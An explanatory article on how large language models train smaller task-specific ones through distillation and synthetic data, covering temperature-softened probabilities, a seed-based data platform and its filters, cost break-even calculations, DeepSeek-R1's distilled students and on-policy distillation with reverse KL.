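# How larger language models train smaller, task-specific ones: methods, costs and checks

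## What it means for a large model to train a small one

Developers often use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to train a much smaller model that does one job. For example, an online shop may want to send each customer complaint to its billing, delivery or account access desk. Its engineers describe the three desks to a large model and have it write several thousand invented complaints, each labelled with the right desk. The large model also labels real complaints from the previous year. The engineers then train a small model on both sets until it can sort new complaints by itself, quickly and for a fraction of the large model's price. When the small model's confidence is low, the software sends the complaint to the large model, an arrangement engineers call a cascade.

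The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The teacher is usually bigger, but it doesn't have to be. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a review of how AI developers use distillation, describes how several leading labs train a model on the judgements of specialised copies no larger than itself.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks the next token and repeats the process. The numbers that determine those scores are the model's parameters, or weights, and training consists of adjusting them. Small language models have from about a hundred million to a few tens of billions of parameters, and the largest models have more than a trillion.

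Hardly anyone would train the complaint sorter from scratch. The engineers would start from a base model, whose weights have already been trained on a lot of general text, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own material. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair an input ("My parcel never came") with the output they want ("delivery") and adjust the weights to make that output more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a program or another model scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This method needs no target output. A teacher can produce the target outputs for supervised fine-tuning or the scores for reinforcement learning.

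### What a teacher can supply

The least informative output a teacher can supply is a label, such as a one-word category for a customer complaint. A score for a student's attempt is, in effect, also a label. The teacher can also write a whole answer, such as a reply to the customer or a worked solution to an arithmetic problem, which the student then trains to reproduce token by token. The most informative output is the teacher's probability for every token that could come next at each position in the text, including tokens it did not write.

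Labels and written answers are text, so anyone with a paid account can collect them, which engineers call black-box access. Getting the teacher's full probabilities generally requires running its weights oneself, which is called white-box access. White-box training also requires the two models' tokens to correspond. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard setup in which the teacher's scores cover a vocabulary that both models share. If the teacher and student split text into different tokens, their scores can't be matched directly without extra work.

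*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not expose their raw scores. Some companies offer a partial version. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, says customers can request up to 20 of the likeliest tokens at each position, with their probabilities, from models that support it. That would be enough for the complaint sorter, which has only three desks to choose from. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the option is unavailable whenever a model reasons before it answers. Customers can switch reasoning off in the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in that guide. So the shop could get probabilities from Luna but only text from Astra. It could also send Astra the same complaint a hundred times and count the answers, which would give a rough estimate of the probabilities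 at about a hundred times the price.

Developers mostly use "distillation" for any training of a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, whether labels, text or probabilities. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* reserves the word for methods that use the teacher's internals, and treats learning from its answers as a related but looser method. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, counts both, and there is a good mathematical reason to do so. With white-box access, training reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's at every token. When only the teacher's text is available, its probabilities are replaced by 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for every other token, which makes the same formula equivalent to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on that text.

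### What the probabilities add

Suppose a complaint reads "You charged me for a parcel that never came", and the teacher's raw scores are 4 for billing, 2 for delivery and 0 for account access. A function called the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used for distillation includes a temperature, T:

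p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0, so the probability of billing is 54.6/63.0. Temperature 2 halves the scores first, to 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials become 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are closer together.

| Desk | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
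|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Delivery | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Account access | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A bare label for this complaint would be just "billing". The last column also shows that the complaint has a fair amount to do with delivery and very little to do with account access. Over thousands of complaints, a student trained on such numbers learns which desks are easy to confuse and which wordings fall between them. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) likewise notes that if a teacher gives several classes a high probability for a picture, the picture probably lies near the boundary between them.

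Training on the teacher's probabilities instead of a bare label changes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a teacher's probabilities q and a student's probabilities p, the usual loss is −Σ q_i log p_i. If one student has the same scores as the teacher and another has the scores for delivery and account access swapped, both have a loss of about 0.14 against the bare label. They give billing the same probability, so training doesn't distinguish between them. Against the teacher's probabilities at temperature 2, the first student's loss is 0.83 and the second's is 0.99, so training pushes the second towards the teacher's order.

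Raising the temperature makes the teacher's smallest probabilities large enough to affect the student's training. The probabilities at temperature 1 already have that order, but good teachers are often so confident that many of the values are close to zero and hardly affect the loss. In Hinton and his co-authors' work on handwritten digits, a teacher might give one 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Those differences hold information about the shapes of the digits. The student trains at the same raised temperature, then goes back to 1 for use. Where the correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues found it best to add a second loss for those, with a considerably lower weight.

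In a digit-recognition test, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. This comparison slightly favours distillation, because the small network that made 146 errors had none of the standard protections against overfitting and the large one had several. Another experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples, so it could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits. After they corrected one setting, the small network's built-in tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

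The best temperature varies. When Hinton and colleagues shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones, perhaps because such a small network learns better without the faintest signals. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried 1, 1.5 and 2 for machine translation and got the best results with 1, which applies no softening.

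### Two things that distillation resembles

People also make models smaller by compression, which cuts down a trained network, for instance by deleting the weights that matter least (pruning) or storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation). Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a second network, which can have a quite different design. The two methods work well together. Kim and Rush distilled a translation model of 221 million parameters into one of 84 million, then pruned 80% of the student's weights. The pruned student had 13 times fewer parameters than the teacher and scored only 0.4 points lower on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Some researchers also use "compression" to include distillation. Those who pioneered distillation in 2006 called it "model compression", and Kim and Rush list distillation and pruning as two branches of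 compression.

Fine-tuning on human data is even closer to training on a large model's outputs. If a clerk had labeled the complaints, the engineers could run exactly the same training step on the clerk's labels. The only difference is where the labels come from, which affects their price, how many are available and what kinds of mistakes they contain. Ba and Caruana point out in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that a student that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy its mistakes.

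The same paper nonetheless has evidence that a teacher's targets can be better to learn from than the original labels. On a speech recognition task, a simple network trained on the original labels got 23.1% of the speech sounds wrong. A network of about the same size got 21.6% wrong after training on the same recordings with the scores of a nine-model teacher instead of the labels. Ba and Caruana suggest that a teacher can reduce the effect of errors in the labels and simplify patterns too intricate for the student to learn directly. The teacher's error rate was 18.5%, so the student closed only about a third of the gap between the first network and the teacher. They attribute the rest of the gap to a lack of extra unlabelled recordings for the teacher to score.

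### From ensembles to chatbots

Early work used ensembles, groups of models whose averaged predictions are more accurate than any single member's but take a lot of computation to run. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) used an ensemble to score a large amount of unlabelled data, then trained one small network on the scores. Ba and Caruana report that the small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues added the temperature and tested the method on a speech recogniser of the kind Google used in Android voice search. A single student kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from an ensemble of ten models. Their paper was rejected by a conference and has since been cited more than 25,000 times.

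Kim and Rush extended the idea to models that generate text. They tested two methods. One trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. The other, which was simpler, had the teacher translate all the training sentences and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. From English into German, the teacher scored 19.5 on BLEU and a small model trained on human translations scored 17.6. Training on word-by-word probabilities raised the small model's score only to 17.7, while training on the teacher's translations raised it to 19.0. From Thai into English, with far less data, the two methods scored about the same. Kim and Rush's explanation is that a small model does better to learn one good translation of each sentence than to spend its limited capacity on every translation the teacher treats as possible. Probabilities hold more information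 than text, but a small student cannot always use it. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, still treats these two methods as the main ones for learning from a teacher's outputs.

That result looks more important now than it did in 2016, because the companies behind large language models sell the text their models generate. From 2023 anyone could pay to use a very capable model as a teacher. In March of that year, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated for under $500. They called the new model Alpaca, and many similar projects followed.

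Later in 2023, a team led by Arnav Gudibande and Eric Wallace tested imitation models of this sort and found that they had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. Van Duijn and colleagues add that such a gap usually shows up only in tests of particular abilities, so fluent answers from a cheap student are weak evidence of what it can do. Judging a student requires knowing what the teacher supplied, how much money and staff time the whole arrangement took, what the student failed to learn, and what it learned that nobody meant to teach it. Because a student can look better than it is, it also matters who checked it, and whether they used real examples kept out of the training or only relied on the teacher's ratings.

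## A narrow-task model built from a few dozen labelled examples

The online shop's engineers may have only a few dozen labelled complaints, which a clerk can sort in an afternoon. *Machine Learning Without Data* (Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues, April 2026) describes a platform that produces a working small model from about that many examples. They wrote the paper for a workshop keynote. All eight work at Distil Labs, which offers the platform, so this is a company's account of its own product.

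The customer supplies a plain-English description of the task and 10 to 50 examples of inputs with the right outputs, known as seed examples. They can also supply documents about the subject. The platform then automatically uses a teacher model to write about 10,000 new examples, filters out the unsuitable ones with a series of rules, and fine-tunes a small model on the rest.

### Getting varied examples out of the teacher

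Engineers who ask a large model for more examples like the seeds tend to get the same few typical cases in slightly different words. The shop would have thousands of complaints about late parcels and hardly any from customers who paid for a parcel that went to a neighbour. The student model would then train on few of the complaints that are hard to sort.

The platform avoids this by choosing what kind of example it wants before the teacher writes anything. It describes each example by properties such as length, topic, difficulty and the correct category. It starts with a broad guess about how common each combination of properties is, called the prior. A language model then notes the properties of every seed example, and the platform updates its guess with Bayes' rule:

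p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

Here θ stands for the properties and D for the seed examples. Suppose 18 of the shop's 30 seed complaints are simple, 9 moderate and 3 complex. If the prior counts as ten imaginary complaints at each level, the totals become 28, 19 and 13. The platform then prompts for a complex complaint 22% of the time, although only 10% of the seeds are complex. The prior thus keeps the less common kinds in the mixture, which stays realistic because it also depends on the seeds.

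For each new example, the platform draws a set of properties and turns them into an instruction, such as "make the complaint moderately complex". It sends the teacher this instruction, the task description and a few randomly chosen seeds. In a sorting task, the platform also picks the category in advance and shows the teacher seeds from that category and from others. The teacher writes a complaint to match the given category, such as "delivery", so it doesn't have to decide which desk a complaint belongs to.

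In practice the platform mainly varies the difficulty, because the company found that controlling more properties sometimes made the results worse. The company settled on 10,000 examples after finding that 5,000 gave worse results and 15,000 gave about the same.

### What the filters remove

Four rules decide which examples reach the student:

- **Length:** the platform rejects an example shorter than the 5th percentile of the seeds or longer than the 95th.
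- **Format:** it rejects anything that doesn't begin with a letter or a digit, which catches stray punctuation and formatting marks.
- **Similarity:** it compares each example with all the seeds and all the examples accepted so far, using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order. "My parcel never came" and "My parcel never arrived" share three words out of four, so they score 0.75. If the highest score is above 0.9, the example is too close to a copy. If it is below 0.1, the example is probably off the subject.
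- **Schema:** when the output has a fixed structure, such as a command to another program, the platform checks that it has the right fields and types of value.

These rules take little compute, but they discard some good examples. They reject "$40 charged twice", a valid complaint, because it begins with a dollar sign. The length rule removes any complaint longer than nearly all the seeds, though some real customers write long ones. None of the four rules checks whether a complaint labelled "delivery" belongs to the delivery desk.

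A filter that does check answers, such as a second model or a program that tests code, can improve the data considerably. Imagine that a teacher is right 90% of the time and writes 1,000 examples, so 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The filter keeps 95% of the right ones, which is 855, and 40% of the wrong ones, which is 40. That leaves 895 examples, or 89.5% of the data, and 855/895 of them, about 95.5%, are correct. In general, if a is the teacher's accuracy and the filter keeps a share r of right examples and a share w of wrong ones, then:

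accuracy after filtering = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·w)

Filtering improves accuracy only if the share of right examples it keeps, r, is larger than the share of wrong ones it keeps, w. A rule that keeps 90% of both discards a tenth of the data and leaves accuracy unchanged at 90%. The length rule probably also removes correctly and wrongly labelled examples at about the same rate.

The formula also leaves out which examples the filter gets wrong. If the 45 correct examples it discarded were mostly unusual complaints, the student has lost its most useful training examples. The 40 incorrect examples it kept may also have something in common, especially if the filter is a judge model that makes the same errors as the teacher.

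### How the students did

Golebiowski and colleagues tested two pairs of models. In the first, the teacher was Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. In the second, the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and the student was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The first student matched or beat its teacher on nine of ten datasets, and the second did so on seven of eight. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the first pair's tasks.

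| Task | 70B teacher | 3B student | Same small model, trained on seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce classification | 90.5 | 91 | 88 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 85 | 92 | 81 |
| Bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 91 | 89.5 | 76 |
| Questions with documents supplied (HotpotQA) | 93 | 95 | 85 |
| Pizza-ordering commands | 50 | 70 | 21 |
| Questions without documents (SQuAD 2.0) | 57 | 64 | – |

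Many of the student's wins are narrow. Its half-point lead in e-commerce is smaller than the one-point standard deviation of its score over three runs. The company says that synthetic data made a large difference on every task, but in e-commerce it added only three points to the score from training on the seeds alone. The second student, Qwen3-4B, already scored 87 on Banking77 and 88 on HotpotQA before any fine-tuning, and the whole process raised those scores to 89 and 93.

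Banking77 was the only dataset on which both students performed worse than their teachers. It has 77 categories, so if the team kept to 50 seed examples, at least 27 categories had none. This may explain the weaker results, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

A comparison like this depends heavily on how the teachers were prompted. They had a fixed prompt and some worked examples from the training data, which is fairer than giving them no examples, but the paper doesn't give the number. The students' training settings came from a search across all the benchmark tasks, which could have given them a small advantage. An unnamed judge model graded the question-answering and extraction tasks. The results for classification and commands are easier to trust because the researchers compared those outputs directly with the right answers.

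A few dozen labelled examples may be enough to train a model, but a customer who wants to repeat the check will need far more labels than the platform asks for. If a student gets 45 out of 50 real complaints right, its true accuracy could be from about 82% to 98%. To measure an accuracy of around 90% to within two points, the shop would need about 900 labelled complaints that were not used to train the student.

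### How a student can beat its teacher

Golebiowski and colleagues give two reasons why a student can outperform its teacher. The filters remove the teacher's mistakes, and a small model can devote all its capacity to one task while the teacher's is spread over many. The first reason doesn't fit their filters very well, since the rules hardly check whether answers are right. The second is possible, but a teacher with over 20 times as many parameters as the student probably has enough capacity to sort bank queries.

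The task setups suggest better explanations for the students' leads. In classification, the teacher writes an example for a given category, which is easier than categorising an example that someone else wrote. With the pizza commands, an answer counts only if it matches the expected command exactly. A teacher that interprets the order correctly but puts the size in the wrong field gets no credit, while the student has been trained on thousands of commands in the approved format. For SQuAD 2.0, the teacher wrote questions and answers from documents, which the platform removed before training so that the student had to memorise the facts. In the test, the teacher had to answer without the documents and had not been trained on that material as the student had, which would explain the second student's 19-point lead.

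A student can also average out some of its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher mislabels one in ten very similar complaints at random, the student fits the data best by learning the label the other nine share. This doesn't work when the teacher always makes the same mistake.

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that writing examples is easier for a model than classifying them. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write training data in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and English, for classifying texts by sentiment, topic and intent, and in English also for detecting sarcasm. It wrote 200 examples per category and discarded those it judged unacceptable. The researchers then trained several small models on this data, repeating each experiment 20 times. When trained on all the synthetic examples, the small models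 scored about 10 percentage points higher on average than the Llama model did when it classified the same texts itself.

The advantage depended heavily on the task. In intent recognition, which here meant sorting requests to a virtual assistant into ten types, small models beat the teacher by up to 40 points in the languages with the least data. In sentiment classification, a fine-tuned small model never overtook the teacher, and in English and German it stayed five points behind. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to large models' original training, which included far more sentiment classification. The shop's desks are more like the intents, because the shop decides what "billing" means.

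This comparison also favours the students, because the teacher had ten human-labelled examples in its prompt when it wrote the training data but none when it classified.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, gave the teacher the same advantage as the students and got quite a different result. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,000 human-made examples for each of three tasks, then used it to teach students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. None of the students beat the teacher. On school science questions, the best student scored 85.7% and the teacher 91.4%. The scores were 83.6 and 86.3 in translation from Assamese, a language of north-east India, and 44.3 and 45.0 in summarising conversations.

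So in most cases where a student beat a larger model, probably only the student had been trained for the task. These results still matter to the shop, which can't cheaply fine-tune the largest commercial models and would otherwise just prompt one. But they are weak evidence that a small model can outdo a large one that has had the same training. They also come from narrow tasks. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained students to follow instructions of all kinds, and reported as a success that they kept 94.7% of their teacher's performance.

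### How much synthetic data helps, and which

Both independent studies find that a teacher is most useful when data is scarce. Pecher and colleagues compared synthetic examples with human-labelled ones and found little difference up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, students trained on human data kept improving, while those trained on synthetic data levelled off. At 400 examples, the gap was as much as 10 points in the languages with less data and 5 points in English and German. Training on synthetic data also failed more often, and some students did worse than random guessing. The researchers blame a lack of variety in the teacher's writing, a problem the Distil Labs platform tries to solve, and point out that they did nothing to encourage variety.

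Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale when training models to follow general instructions. With 10,000 examples, students trained to match a teacher's probabilities scored up to 5 points higher than those given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The advantage disappeared above roughly 80,000 examples, and with all 939,000 the two methods scored 51.5 and 51.6. With that much data, the students could learn nearly everything from it that the teacher had. A stronger teacher that had also learned from other data still added about 4 points.

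For the three narrow tasks, they also had a teacher write and label 100,000 synthetic examples. The table shows their results for the smallest student. "Mixed" means it trained on the human and synthetic examples together, and "two stages" means it trained on the synthetic examples first, then the human ones.

| Task | Human data only, with teacher | Mixed | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 69.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
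| Summarising | 38.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| Science questions | 38.1 | 70.2 | 70.3 |

Liu and colleagues argue that mixing dilutes the good data. With 1,000 human examples among 100,000 synthetic ones, only about one example in a hundred comes from a person. Training in two stages beat mixing for every task and every student size, but only by 0.1 to 2.4 points, while mixing alone had already raised the smallest student's science score by 32 points. Dilution therefore seems a much smaller problem than having too little data. But the two-stage order takes no extra work, so the shop might as well train on the invented complaints first and finish with the clerk's.

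Adding more synthetic data brought less and less improvement, so it may help to choose the examples more carefully. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) bases this choice on the student's weaknesses. In each round, the student answered a set of maths or logic problems, and the researchers picked the 1,000 problems where it had given its answer the lowest probability. The teacher wrote new problems modelled on those, and the researchers retrained the student from the start on all the data collected so far. Choosing problems at random took between 33% and 100% more data to reach the same accuracy.

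Asking a large model to judge which problems were hard cost much more and generally worked no better. Two methods designed to pick a diverse set barely beat random choice. Kessler and colleagues suspect this is because the teacher's rewriting already adds a lot of random variation. The problems they tested have definite answers, so the result may not apply to sorting complaints, but it suggests that variety helps mainly where the student still makes mistakes.

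A method from He and colleagues tests the teacher and student on each topic within a subject, then has the teacher write more examples wherever the student's score is more than 30% below its own. If the teacher sorted 90% of refund complaints correctly and the student 60%, the student would fall short by 30/90, or 33%, so the teacher would write more refund complaints.

A lack of variety can get much worse over several generations. If a company trains each model on the previous one's outputs, rare cases gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse. For instance, if one complaint in 1,000 concerns a forged signature, a batch of 1,000 generated complaints has a 37% chance of including none, and a model trained only on that batch can't learn about them. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that collapse is inevitable when each generation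 trains only on synthetic data. The usual reply is that the original data can be kept. In the studies they review, including real data in every generation's training set made collapse much less of a problem, provided there was enough of it. A shop that trains one student from one teacher avoids this loop, but would enter it if it used each year's student to label the next year's training data and deleted the clerk's examples.

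### When the small model pays for itself

A small model costs money before it handles a single complaint, then saves a little on each one. The number of requests needed to recover the initial cost is:

requests needed = fixed cost / (large-model cost per request − small-model cost per request)

If the fixed cost is $21,500 and each request costs $0.01 on the large model and $0.0005 on the small one, the small model breaks even after about 2.3 million requests (21,500/0.0095). A shop with 100,000 complaints a month would take almost two years to reach that point.

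Very little of the fixed cost is for computing. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, generating 10,000 synthetic complaints would cost $140 if each took 1,000 tokens of instructions and 150 of output. This assumes the provider's terms allow the shop to train on them. OpenAI has closed its own fine-tuning service to new users, but Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, charges $0.50 per million tokens to train a small one. Four passes through 10,000 examples of 300 tokens each would cost $6. The other $21,000 or so would pay for people to define the task, label the test complaints, connect the model to the shop's software and investigate recurring errors, such as refund complaints sent to the wrong desk.

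The cost per request varies much more. The next table assumes 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, at October and November 2026 prices from OpenAI, Fireworks AI and Anthropic's *Pricing*. The student's price is the $0.20 per million tokens that Fireworks AI's *Serverless Pricing* listed in May for models of 4 to 16 billion parameters, or $0.00021 per request.

| Large model | Cost per request | Requests needed to recover $21,500 |
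|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.01 | 2.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.005 | 4.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0025 | 9.4 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.00125 | 20.7 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.00018 | Never |

The last row complicates the Distil Labs results because GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher in their second pair, costs slightly less per request on this host than its 4-billion-parameter student. The teacher uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is much cheaper to run than its size suggests. A student that has learned the task can work with shorter instructions, but even with 200 tokens of input and 5 of output, it would take about 155 million requests to recover the money spent on it.

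Discounts for the large model raise the break-even point. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait, and charges a twentieth of the normal rate when Opus 5.5 reads instructions it has recently stored. Reasoning lowers the break-even point. If Astra wrote 500 tokens of billed reasoning before each answer, a request would cost $0.03, and the shop would break even after about 720,000 requests.

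A shop that rents a dedicated machine pays by the hour, however few complaints arrive. Fireworks AI rents out an H100, a common data-centre chip, for $8 an hour, or $5,760 for 30 days of continuous use. The same money would buy 576,000 requests to Astra. A shop with 100,000 complaints a month would spend only $1,000 on Astra, so renting the chip full-time would cost more than it saved. Some customers have reasons other than cost to run a small model. Golebiowski and colleagues mention defence and financial companies whose data can't leave their own systems, so they may not be able to use the large commercial model.

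The shop also has to pay to retrain the small model whenever the task changes. If it opens a fourth desk for returns, engineers can add a sentence to the large model's prompt, but the small model needs new examples, another round of training and a new set of labelled complaints for testing. Each retraining adds to the fixed cost in the formula, so four retrainings at $5,000 each would raise the original break-even point from 2.3 million requests to 4.4 million. At 100,000 complaints a month, the small model saves $950 a month. If the desks change every five months, it saves $4,750 between retrainings, which is less than each retraining costs, so the shop never recovers its money. At a million complaints a month, about two weeks of savings cover a retraining.

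## Passing reasoning to smaller models: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

Unlike the complaint sorter, which writes a single word, a model that solves a mathematics problem may write thousands of tokens of working before its answer, and one mistake can make all the later steps wrong. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large model that writes out its working like this, along with six smaller models it had trained on text written by R1.

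DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how the teacher learned to reason. The company started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program checked whether each one was right. Reinforcement learning then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

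Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training applies an answer's advantage to all its tokens, making them more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, without giving it examples of reasoning to copy. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The AIME has 30 questions a year, and researchers usually report a model's average over many attempts. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages that alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

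### What DeepSeek's students learned

DeepSeek made its teaching material in one of those stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how a partly trained R1 wrote many candidate answers and DeepSeek kept the best, a method called rejection sampling. DeepSeek then mixed these answers with examples of tasks that need no reasoning. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, whereas the Distil Labs filters in the previous section hardly checked whether a label was right.

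DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, without using reinforcement learning on them. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on small models, but the distilled models did better.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, later gave scores for five of the six students. All scores are percentages, and the last column covers the 2024 questions translated into 55 languages.

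| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024, 55 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 56.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 44.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 22.8 | 12.4 |

On the 2024 exam, the three largest students came within about ten points of R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the 32B and 70B students beat o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in mathematics and coding.

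The scores in the other two columns are lower. The 2025 exam took place in February, after DeepSeek had released the models, so the company could not have trained them on it. R1 lost 10 points compared with the year before and the 32B student lost 23. Different questions explain some of that drop, but R1 answered the same ones and lost less. When the problems were translated, R1 lost 6 points, the 32B student 28 and the 70B student 41, although the mathematics had not changed. The students probably learned to reason mainly in the languages of R1's examples.

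This kind of training had looked unpromising since *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The paper found that the ChatGPT imitators described earlier had copied ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. They also fell short in coding and problem solving, and the people hired to grade the answers had trouble seeing the difference.

DeepSeek's students show almost the reverse. The 32B student was 7 points behind R1 on AIME 2024, but it scored 60.8 against R1's 92.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, and 55.0 against 85.5 on creative writing. Base models had become much better since 2023, which was the improvement the earlier study had recommended. DeepSeek's examples also included full working, a program could check many of the results, and there were about 15 times as many examples as Alpaca had used. DeepSeek changed all of these at once, so its results don't show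 which mattered most.

### Mistakes the teacher never makes

All six students learned from text that the teacher had written, a method researchers call off-policy distillation. (In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model whose behaviour is being trained.) Its main weakness is compounding error. Suppose a student must calculate the price of three $17 shirts with a $6 discount, and writes "3 × 17 = 41". A strong teacher doesn't make that mistake, so in its examples the next step starts from 51. The student has no example of noticing the 41 and going back. It has to continue from a kind of text it has never trained on, which makes another mistake more likely.

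Long answers make this much worse. If a student goes astray once in every 10,000 tokens on average and never recovers, a 1,000-token answer would contain an average of about 48 tokens written after the mistake. A 2,000-token answer would contain about 187, nearly four times as many. If the student always recovered within 20 tokens, those averages would be at most about 2 and 4. DeepSeek allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens per answer in its tests, so the ability to recover matters a great deal.

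R1's outputs are better than most training data for teaching a smaller model to recover from mistakes. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero began to write "wait" and recheck earlier steps. R1 does this too, so its examples include recoveries. But they show recoveries from R1's own mistakes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters makes many that R1 doesn't.

### Scoring the student's own writing

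In on-policy distillation, the student rather than the teacher writes the text, and the teacher scores it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by a company that sells a model-training service, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like playing with a coach who grades every move.

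The algorithm has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a training question.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have written the same token at that point. The teacher generates no text, so this takes a single pass through its network.
3. The software computes a penalty for each token by subtracting the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's.
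4. Training adjusts the student's weights to make tokens with a positive penalty less probable and tokens with a negative penalty more probable. The updated student then writes new answers.

If p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's, the penalty is:

log p − log q = log(p / q)

Suppose the student generates "41" with a probability of 0.6, and the teacher's probability for "41" is 0.05. The penalty is ln(0.6/0.05) = ln 12, or about 2.5. If the student instead generated a token with a probability of 0.1, and the teacher's probability for it was 0.4, the penalty would be about −1.4, so training would make the student more likely to generate that token.

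The average penalty over all the tokens the student could have written is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Here v runs over the vocabulary. If only three tokens are possible, with student probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and teacher probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.1, the three terms are 1.49, −0.31 and 0, which add up to 1.18. The total is zero if the two models' probabilities match exactly and positive if they don't.

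Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises the forward KL, which swaps p and q. The difference matters when a small student can't learn everything the teacher does. Suppose the teacher solves half its problems with algebra and half with graphs, and the student uses only algebra. The student's reverse KL is ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives zero probability to the graph solutions the teacher uses. Forward KL therefore pushes the student to attempt both methods, even if it is bad at graphs, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one. Kim and Rush's translation models also did better when they learned one good translation instead of all possible ones.

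A disadvantage of reverse KL is that the student gets scores only for what it writes, so it can't learn a useful step that it never writes. Thinking Machines and the Qwen team both fine-tune the student on a teacher's text before on-policy training.

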